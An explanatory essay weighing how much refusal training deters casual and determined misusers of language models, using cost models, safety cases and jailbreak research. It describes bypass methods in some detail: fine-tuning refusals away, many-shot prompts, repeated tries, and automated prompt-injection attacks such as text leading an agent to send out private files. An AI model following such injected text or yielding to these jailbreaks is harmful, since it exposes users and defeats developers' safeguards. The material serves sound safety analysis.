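# What refusal training deters: casual misusers and determined adversaries

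## Refusal training and the argument from friction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with almost any task that involves words or code, including some harmful ones. Developers therefore use refusal training, a kind of fine-tuning (further training of a model that already works), to make their models decline requests the developers consider harmful. For example, a model should refuse to help someone build a bomb, and perhaps suggest something safer.

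People have been getting round refusals for about as long as chatbots have had them, and researchers keep publishing new ways to do it. Defenders of refusal training often accept this. They argue that refusals were only ever going to stop people who weren't trying very hard, and that stopping those people is worth a good deal. On this view, a refusal works by friction, meaning the time, skill, money or risk that a safeguard adds to getting a harmful answer.

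### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and refusals come mostly from this stage.

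The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests and pairs ordinary ones with useful replies and harmful ones with refusals. Training makes the model more likely to produce these answers by minimising the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens), where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the paired answer. With enough examples, the model also refuses new harmful requests because they resemble ones in the collection.

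In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores two points higher, it wins about 88% of the time. The language model then writes more answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the human raters preferred refusals to harmful answers, refusals score well on harmful requests. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a way to aim for this directly, by adding pairs of harmless and harmful answers to the comparison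 data.

Someone has to decide which requests count as harmful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has the model follow instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that stays within safe limits. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best single policy for all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so answering is probably fine. A request for detailed instructions for making such gases at home deserves more hesitation.

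Any such line will block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. A model trained to guard against suspicious wording will refuse some harmless people who use it, so developers can't simply increase refusals until no harmful request gets through. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters refused 17.5% of prompts that looked like attacks but asked for nothing harmful.

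Refusal training does not delete what a model learned in pre-training. It makes harmful answers unlikely in the kinds of conversation it covered, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover everything. That gap leaves room for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Command-V* (2025) defines an effective refusal as one that declines or redirects the user to a safe alternative, and gives a bad actor nothing useful. By that standard, a reply full of warnings still fails as a refusal if it contains something a bad actor could use.

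The definition covers only inputs. A person can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, by retraining it.

### The work factor

The idea that an imperfect barrier may be good enough, depending on who is trying to get past it, is much older than chatbots. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it a standard form in 1975, in a tutorial on protecting information in computers. They called the effort needed to get around a protection its "work factor" and recommended comparing it with the resources of a potential attacker.

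Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who types each one at a terminal, at five seconds a try, would need up to about 26 days without sleep. A computer that tests a million a second would finish in under half a second. Whether the password is secure therefore depends on the attacker.

Saltzer and Schroeder took the work factor principle from analysts of physical security and warned that it fitted computers only imperfectly. Many protections have no list of combinations to try, so an attacker waits for a hardware fault or looks for a design mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. This problem is severe for refusal training. A jailbreaker is looking for a phrasing or situation that the training failed to cover, which might take a minute or a month. Once one person has found it, others may be able to copy it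 with almost no effort, so the same refusal can have a far lower work factor for them than for the discoverer.

The tutorial also advised designers to start from no access and grant permission case by case. A mistake in such a system locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access by default lets an intruder in, possibly unnoticed. Refusal training takes the riskier approach, since the model answers by default and declines the exceptions. It is hard to see how a general-purpose assistant could work otherwise, but its failures tend to go unnoticed as a result.

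### The argument and its premises

Applied to refusals, the work-factor idea becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people who would misuse a model have little skill or little motivation.
2. A refusal stops most of those people.
3. Those who get past it could have done the harm anyway.
4. Refusal training is therefore adequate by itself.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If it held without exception, and at the same scale of harm, a model would add nothing to what jailbreakers do, however many of them there were. The other two premises give a reason to believe it. Refusals filter out people who can't or won't make an effort, and those who remain are presumably capable people with other means. So the argument holds only if the ability to get past a refusal correlates with the ability to do the harm unaided.

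Nobody seems to defend the argument in this strong form. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made the clearest case for friction in late 2023. Their paper, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, defended RLHF against the complaint that attackers can defeat it. Their typical casual adversary is a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. They argued that such users lack the time and expertise to install and modify an open model, and that a refusal makes misuse harder for them. Refusals are irrelevant against a government that can train its own model. They may be useless even against a scammer or a terrorist group, who need only a small budget to pay someone to remove the refusals from an open model.

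That is close to accepting all three premises, but Narayanan and colleagues rejected the conclusion. They reasoned that if capable attackers will have unrestricted models whatever any one developer does, society has to put its defences where the attacks happen, on social media platforms or in vulnerable software. They counted training as one of several defences even against casual users, and advised against relying on it at all for catastrophic risks without fundamental breakthroughs.

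They also compared refusals to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage, and contrasted this with software security, where one can be disastrous. The comparison supports the argument from friction, because a filter that catches most bad posts is a success. But they limited it to plain chatbots producing problematic text, and expected it to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy. Developers now build models as agents that use tools and run code, so the comparison covers less than it did in 2023.

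The developers' own documents offer no stronger support. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that "Safety is much more than model behavior", pointing to monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers. Anthropic tells its model that it need not be the last line of defence, since other safeguards exist. Since May 2025, Anthropic has backed up the training for a narrow class of the most dangerous information with classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

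Open-weight releases are a harder test, because the developer can't add monitoring afterwards or take the model back. OpenAI assumed in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that "determined attackers" could remove the refusals. To simulate such an attack, it retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the High level. OpenAI also found that on most of its biology tests, some existing open model already scored about as well. Neither finding depends on refusals holding, and the second resembles the claim that jailbreakers could have managed anyway, except that here the alternative is other models.

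Anyone who judges a model's danger by how often it refuses tacitly assumes the strong version of the argument from friction. A refusal rate measures how a model responds to people who ask once and don't modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), extra training that rewarded a gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe prompts brought its refusal rate on them close to zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its abilities on general benchmarks. The original model's refusal rate could not have shown how dangerous the retrained copy was.

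### Where the critics press

Few critics dispute that most misusers are casual, but refusal training should be judged by how much harm it prevents rather than how many misusers it stops. Anthropic allows for this in its 1,000-user exercise, where it holds that some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to hurt others. For such a task, stopping most misusers may leave nearly all of the expected harm in place.

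One objection to the claim that refusals stop casual people is that getting past them may take too little effort to deter anyone, which is an empirical question. A more basic objection, made by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI safety is not a model property*, is that much misuse never triggers a refusal, so even an unskilled misuser meets no friction. They pointed out that a phishing email can be an ordinary message that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, outside the text given to the model, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards.

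Safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related complaint in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They observe that their field traditionally assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, whereas work on language models tends to consider the model apart from any specific application. A model deciding whether to refuse has to rely on the context the user supplies, which may be false. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it, so a rule based on content alone will obstruct legitimate users and still let some adversaries through.

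Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions for content that is bad however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, and said that they did not think aligning models was useless. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, partly because casual misusers often supply the missing context themselves. In an example from Anthropic, a model should answer a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not one who adds that it is for killing his sister. The second user could ask again without mentioning his sister, but refusals do some good to the extent that people like him don't bother.

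### Casual, determined, novice, expert

The remaining premise, that those who get through could have done the harm anyway, depends on what sort of person gets through. "Casual" and "determined" blur together at least four things:

- **Skill** is really two abilities, getting round a model's refusals and carrying out the harmful task. Someone can have either without the other.
- **Motivation** is how much a person wants the harmful result.
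- **Resources** are money, time, equipment and helpers.
- **Persistence** is what a person does after a refusal: stop, or try again.

A user's persistence often doesn't match their motivation to do harm. A bored student may spend an evening trying to trick a chatbot into describing a crime that he has no wish to commit. A furious ex-partner may get one refusal and go straight to a search engine. Companies' policies already separate some qualities of misusers, such as persistence and resources. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, since replaced, addressed persistence by requiring that safeguards on the company's more dangerous models withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse. The company later addressed resources when it admitted, in announcing a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve robustness against state-level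 misuse alone.

Two distinctions matter most for the argument from friction: whether a person keeps trying, and whether they could do the harm without help. Below, "novice" means someone without expertise in the harmful task.

| | Novice in the harmful task | Expert in the harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives up after a refusal** | The refusal may well prevent the harm | The refusal costs some convenience |
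| **Keeps trying** | The refusal prevents harm only if it holds | The model mostly saves time or adds scale |

A simple division into casual and determined people tends to compare the casual novice with the determined expert, and the argument works tolerably well for those two. It fails for the determined novice, who lacks the knowledge to do the harm but has the patience to keep asking, or the money to pay somebody who can get round the refusals. The terrorist group that Narayanan and colleagues imagined, looking for bomb-making instructions on a small budget, is an example. If such people get past a refusal, that doesn't show that they could have managed without the model.

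The share of determined misusers who are novices depends on the harm. Hardly anyone needs expert help to write a cruel message, so few of the people who try are novices. Very few people could make a biological weapon, so almost everyone who might keep asking for help with one is a novice.

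## How to calculate the harm a refusal prevents

The harm a refusal prevents depends on who is asking and what they do after being refused. A small formula separates these two factors.

The expected harm from one answered request, v, is the chance that the person uses the answer to do harm multiplied by how bad that harm would be. If n people ask a model for the same kind of harmful help and it answers all of them, the total expected harm is nv.

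Now suppose the model refuses. A share b of the group, the bypass rate, gets the answer out of the same model anyway. That leaves n(1 − b) people still blocked. Among these, a share s, the substitution rate, finds equally useful help somewhere else, perhaps from another model or a website. Only n(1 − b)(1 − s) people end up without help. Adding up over the groups, with k as the label for a group:

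harm prevented = Σ nₖ(1 − bₖ)(1 − sₖ)vₖ

harm without refusals = Σ nₖvₖ

Testers can learn something about b by attacking the model, but s depends on what is available elsewhere. Policy writers call the underlying idea "marginal risk". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also cautions that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm could follow, partly because people can go on retraining the model. The testing organisation FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards vary greatly by company. Someone whom one model stops could therefore try another, so a company's substitution rate depends partly on its competitors' bypass rates.

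The value of s also varies from person to person. Many people lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, but highly motivated people may well do it. Not everyone who is blocked goes elsewhere. Criminologists have looked for this kind of displacement after crime-prevention projects and found it to be the exception.

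### Two invented cases

The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates of anything.

| | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| People asking (n) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Bypass rate (b) | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Substitution rate (s) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Still blocked, n(1 − b) | 8,000 | 5 |
| Left without help, n(1 − b)(1 − s) | 5,600 | 0.5 |

In the equal-harm case, v is 1 for everyone, as it might be if they all wanted to send the same sort of abusive message. Without refusals, they would cause 10,100 units of harm. Refusals prevent 5,600.5 of those units, or about 55%.

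In the unequal-harm case, v is 0.001 for a casual user and 10 for a determined one. Without refusals, casual users would cause 10 units of harm in total and determined users 1,000. Refusals prevent 5.6 units from casual users and 5 from determined ones, or 10.6 of the 1,010 units, about 1% of the total harm.

The same people gave up in both cases, so a developer that counted them would report the same success each time, with more than half of all would-be misusers deterred. In the unequal-harm case, multiplying the average harm per request, 0.1 units, by the 5,600.5 people left without help gives 560 units, more than fifty times the right answer. This calculation wrongly assumes that the people who gave up were as dangerous as the people who didn't.

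Refusals prevent 56% of the harm casual users would do and 0.5% of the harm determined users would do, whatever the values of v. The overall percentage in each case is the average of these two, weighted by each group's share of the potential harm. Casual users account for 99% of that harm in the equal-harm case and 1% in the unequal-harm case. If they accounted for half, refusals would prevent about 28% of it.

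The 1% figure is arguably unfair to refusal training, since most of the determined users would have found help even if this model had never existed. If people who get past the refusals would otherwise have found substitutes at the same rate as people who stay blocked, the harm that an unguarded model adds to the world is Σ nₖ(1 − sₖ)vₖ, or 107 units in the unequal-harm case. Refusals prevent about 10% of the added harm in that case and 80% in the equal-harm case.

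The claim that people who get past a refusal could have done the harm anyway is true of nine in ten determined users in the unequal-harm case. The remaining tenth get the answer from this model and could not have got it elsewhere. They account for 95 units of harm, about nine times as much as the refusals prevent.

### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the next table changes a single number in the unequal-harm case and leaves the others alone.

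| Change | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% |
| Casual bypass rate falls from 0.2 to 0 | 1.2% |
| Casual substitution rate falls from 0.3 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Determined bypass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Determined bypass rate falls from 0.95 to 0 | 10.5% |
| Determined substitution rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Number of determined users falls from 100 to 10 | 5.5% |
| Harm per determined user falls from 10 to 1 | 5.5% |

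Perfect refusals for casual users would hardly change the result, because there is so little harm to prevent. Perfect refusals for determined users would prevent ten times as much of their harm as now but still leave about 90% of it, because most of those users would go elsewhere. The effects of the two rates also multiply, so halving either b or s for determined users prevents only a few per cent of the harm, while setting both to 0.5 prevents 25%. A refusal that is hard to get past therefore prevents more harm when other developers have one too.

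In the equal-harm case, the priorities reverse. Stopping every casual bypass would raise the share of harm prevented from 55% to 69%, while stopping every determined bypass would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

The numbers that matter most are probably the hardest to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one model, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor. The experts disagreed much more about the quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than about the probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. In the formula for refusals, n and v are the unbounded quantities, and the gap between 55% and 1% came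 entirely from v. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Splitting attackers into groups helps even when the numbers are poor, because it forces people to say which attackers they are worried about. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies the volume of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each does. It sorts cyberattackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in bulk to state-level operators.

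### What the formula leaves out

The calculation counts someone who gets an answer after a month of trying the same as someone who gets it in a minute, though a month may be long enough for an angry person to calm down. Substitutes also vary in usefulness, but s includes only those as useful as the refused answer. A blocked person who finds help half as good should perhaps count as half prevented.

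A refusal could make a determined person easier or harder to catch, depending on what they do next. If they keep asking, they leave a record with the company that runs the model, and the company may ban or report them. They leave no such record if they switch to a downloaded open-weight model.

The formula treats the bypass rate b as fixed, but one person's discovery can change it for everyone. If someone posts an easy jailbreak and the casual bypass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the harm prevented in the equal-harm case drops from 55% to 7%.

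The formula also leaves out the harm of refusing harmless requests. Suppose refusals harm 10,000 legitimate users by 0.001 units each, or 10 units in total. That is negligible compared with the 5,600 units that refusals prevent in the equal-harm case, but it nearly cancels the 10.6 units they prevent in the unequal-harm case.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A single bypass rate doesn't account for differences in how long people will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses time instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request.

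They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, which is narrower than the definition used so far. They count only attempts that last more than two weeks, so their calculation leaves out people who give up after a refusal. This amounts to setting v at zero for casual users, which seems right for a catastrophe that takes weeks of work.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. It then pays a red team to try to get past the model's safeguards and obtain answers. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The developer uses these scores to plot requests fulfilled against time spent for each red-teamer. Red-teamers should be better at getting past safeguards than the average novice, so that any error overstates the danger.

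Next, experts estimate p(t), the chance that a novice who invests time t succeeds. They do this for a world without the assistant and for one with the unguarded assistant. The safeguards stretch the unguarded curve. If an unguarded user makes Q useful requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose a project needs 100 requests and a novice makes two a day, so it takes 50 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 50 with an unguarded model. A novice willing to spend only 60 days on the project would quit before then.

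The yearly risk R then combines the number of attempts a, the damage per success D, and the distribution f(t) of how long novices are willing to spend:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates the harm expected with the guarded assistant and subtracts the harm expected without the assistant to get the uplift. This subtraction serves the same purpose as the substitution rate because it removes the harm novices could have done with other resources. In the unequal-harm case above, the uplift would be about 96 units. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer compare the uplift with a threshold chosen in advance and withhold the assistant if the uplift is too high. The decision doesn't depend on the percentage of harm the safeguards prevent.

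They also account for people copying jailbreaks by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, which works on practically any question. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts are slow. A developer that can respond within one month has time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. But the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone new to try, which is rather optimistic. They acknowledge that the case is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

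The method also can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the hypothetical developer uses classifiers, identity checks and account bans as well. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer could choose assumptions that err on the safe side. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which also converts tests of a model's abilities into a risk estimate, notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone, the group this method concentrates on.

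### Why many weak targets are never attacked

The safety case holds the number of attempts fixed, but a barrier can also change how many people try. This idea is familiar in the economics of computer crime. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines why most internet users ignore most security advice, yet estimates put the share who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, nearly everyone should be a victim.

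Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs the attack to pay on average. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit is

(1 − q) Σ pᵢGᵢ − C

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, q is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. Consider people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they share that account. An apparently easy $100 has become a millionth of a dollar per person attacked, and the people with bad passwords are safe because there are too few of them to be worth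 looking for.

A refusal can work in the same way by adding to C. If it adds enough to make a fraud unprofitable, the criminal drops the scheme, even though he could have got past the refusal, and all the potential victims benefit. The harm prevented shows up as a smaller n, which a test of the bypass rate doesn't measure. So a high bypass rate in a laboratory doesn't prove that refusals prevent nothing.

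How much the friction from refusals deters an attacker depends on whether he has to overcome it repeatedly. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, distinguished attacks that take barely more effort as the number of targets grows from attacks that take some effort for each target. Even a little effort per target can stop an attack from scaling. If a jailbreak keeps working, the attacker only has to find it once, and an evening's effort spread over a million scam messages is close to nothing per message. Friction would deter a bulk attacker much more if his jailbreaks kept failing and he had to keep finding new ones.

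The model also covers only attackers who want money and don't know their victims. Florêncio and Herley explicitly excluded attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone who is after one particular person. The weakest link matters again when an attacker has a particular target, because he will look for it. An abusive ex-partner or a terrorist doesn't need an attack to be profitable on average across a million people. The model is therefore a good reason to expect friction to reduce some kinds of fraud, but not to expect it to stop people with a grievance or a cause.

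Language models may also undo some of the protection that attackers' costs used to provide. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that criminals have mostly ignored software with only a few hundred users, however badly protected, because there was too little to gain. If a model makes it cheap to find flaws in such software, attacking it could become profitable. Estimates based on past crime figures would then understate the harm of answering a request, because many weak targets weren't worth attacking when those figures were collected.

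## How much extra effort training demands of an attacker

Refusal training makes harmful answers improbable but usually leaves the knowledge behind them in place, so an attacker needs to make those answers probable again. The work this takes varies enormously with the method. Training that makes a harmful answer hundreds of millions of times less likely for one person may only quadruple the work for another person using a different method.

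Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge largely intact. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that answered 93.9% of a set of school maths problems correctly, and fine-tuned it to refuse them, which it then did 95.5% of the time. Further fine-tuning on questions with proper answers removed the refusals with little loss of accuracy. Refusals that a developer builds up over months of post-training may be more deeply ingrained than these, but the retrained gpt-oss model described earlier also kept its abilities after losing its refusals.

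### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking means filling a very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. On Claude 2.0, the attack had little effect with few examples but a large effect with many. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

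| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts was nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The basic version of the attack also required access through a programming interface, because the ordinary chat websites didn't support it. Few casual misusers would have managed that, though partly for reasons unrelated to refusal training.

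Anil and colleagues found a simple relationship between the number of examples, n, and the probability P of a particular harmful answer:

−log P ≈ Cn^(−α)

The left-hand side is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the answer is with one example, and α sets how quickly it becomes more likely as examples are added. The full formula adds a constant, K, which would cap the probability however many examples the attacker used.

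Ordinary refusal training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised C, left α almost unchanged, and did not change K much. Extra training on short versions of the attack, with up to ten examples, had the same effect.

If C = 20 and α = 0.5, which are invented numbers, the harmful answer has a probability of e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, with one example. The attacker needs n = 20² = 400 examples to raise it to e^(−1), or 37%. If more training doubles C to 40, the probability with one example drops to about 4 in a billion billion, but the attacker needs only 40² = 1,600 examples to reach 37%, four times as many as before.

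In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), so a smaller α helps the defender. At α = 0.25, doubling C would demand 16 times as many examples. But Anil and colleagues found that α tended to be larger in larger models. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the invented case, the attacker would need about 470 examples instead of 1,600. He would also need fewer if he could lower C, which Anil and colleagues did by combining the attack with another jailbreak. At α = 0.5, halving C would cut the number of examples to a quarter.

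Limiting the length of prompts would help by blocking attacks that don't fit. An attack with 1,600 examples of the length used in the original tests would take more than half a million tokens. But the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had already reached 10 million tokens when Anil and colleagues were writing, and shortening them makes a model less useful.

Reducing α has a similar drawback. People routinely put examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, and Anil and colleagues found the same sort of curve when they tested this on harmless tasks. They suspect that one mechanism lies behind both. If so, training that stopped a model from picking up harmful patterns might also stop it from picking up useful ones.

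### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with long attacks ending in a proper response. For attacks meant to make the model insult its user, the slope of the curve went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is essentially flat, so adding examples to the prompt no longer helped the attacker.

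Even a slope of −0.013 can have a large effect. For a long answer, −log P can easily be 150, because the model has to produce every token of it. Reducing that by 6% makes the answer about 8,000 times more likely.

With 48 examples, the most that reliably fitted into the model's context window, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, so it hadn't just become more cautious about everything. For one set of harmful questions, adding examples still made the attack more effective after fine-tuning, but more slowly than before. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start working again on those questions at about 256 examples, roughly four times as much text as the model could accept.

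The two teams may have reached different conclusions because they trained on attacks of different lengths. Anil and colleagues used up to ten examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery used between eight and 65. If so, a model may need to see long attacks in training to resist them. It is also hard to say whether the curve would stay flat over thousands of examples, because this can't be tested on a small model with a short context window.

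### Trying again and again

A much cruder way past a refusal is to keep asking, perhaps with small changes each time. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 0.1% chance of getting the answer, someone who gives up after ten tries has about a 1% chance of getting it. After 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. A person making one try a minute would need almost 17 hours to make 1,000 tries, but a program can make that many within an hour.

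Here the attacker's work grows in proportion to the improvement in training. If training cuts p to a tenth of its value, the attacker needs ten times as many tries, as long as nobody notices the attempts and closes the account.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. But because the requests differed in difficulty, the average of that chance over all of them fell much more slowly for most of the models, roughly as a power of the number of tries.

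Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining ones are harder. Suppose half of the requests have a 1 in 10 chance of working on each try, a quarter have a 1 in 100 chance, an eighth have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on. The table shows how many would still be unanswered after repeated tries.

| Tries per request | Share of all requests still unanswered | Share of the easiest half still unanswered |
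|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 16% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 8% | practically none |

Each tenfold increase in effort halves the number of unanswered requests. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, even though the failure rate on each individual request falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that an overall power law requires a concentration of very hard requests. Llama 3 8B was the exception in their data because it had no such concentration. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, so the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

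*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that there is a fixed power law, which would let developers measure the first hundred tries and calculate the rest. In tests of 400 harmful requests on open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. A developer who assumed that the early exponent would last would therefore overestimate how many requests still fail after many tries.

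Biroli's alternative assumes that the difficulty of requests follows roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to results from up to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 variations to within about 23%. Power laws fitted to the same data were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. Some other researchers had reported that the unanswered share eventually starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of test sets, since eventually only the hardest request is left. These results come from fairly small models, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

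An attack's average success rate reveals little about the requests a model keeps refusing longest, and these may matter most. If they are the most dangerous requests, refusals prevent more harm than the average suggests, but if the model keeps refusing them only because of how they happen to be worded, the average is a better guide. An attacker whose project needs many answers will also tend to be delayed by the ones that are hardest to get.

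### Training against an automated attacker

The formula for repeated tries assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model that could see the target's responses and revise its attack succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate tries.

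GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which gave the defenders harder practice. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

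Most of this work concerned prompt injections, not jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text gets a model to disobey the instructions it is supposed to follow. Text on a web page might, for instance, lead an AI agent to send out its user's private files. On one class of attack, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of this kind, failures fell to a sixth of those of the company's best model four months earlier.

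A model trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker, so results on unfamiliar attacks are more informative. Wallace and colleagues excluded some scenarios and types of attack from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these groups, and 89% in the best group. That is a real improvement in general resistance, though far below the 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections that it resisted.

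The experiment also shows how much a measured bypass rate depends on the attacker. Human testers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the same set. Based on the human result alone, GPT-5.1 would have seemed fairly secure.

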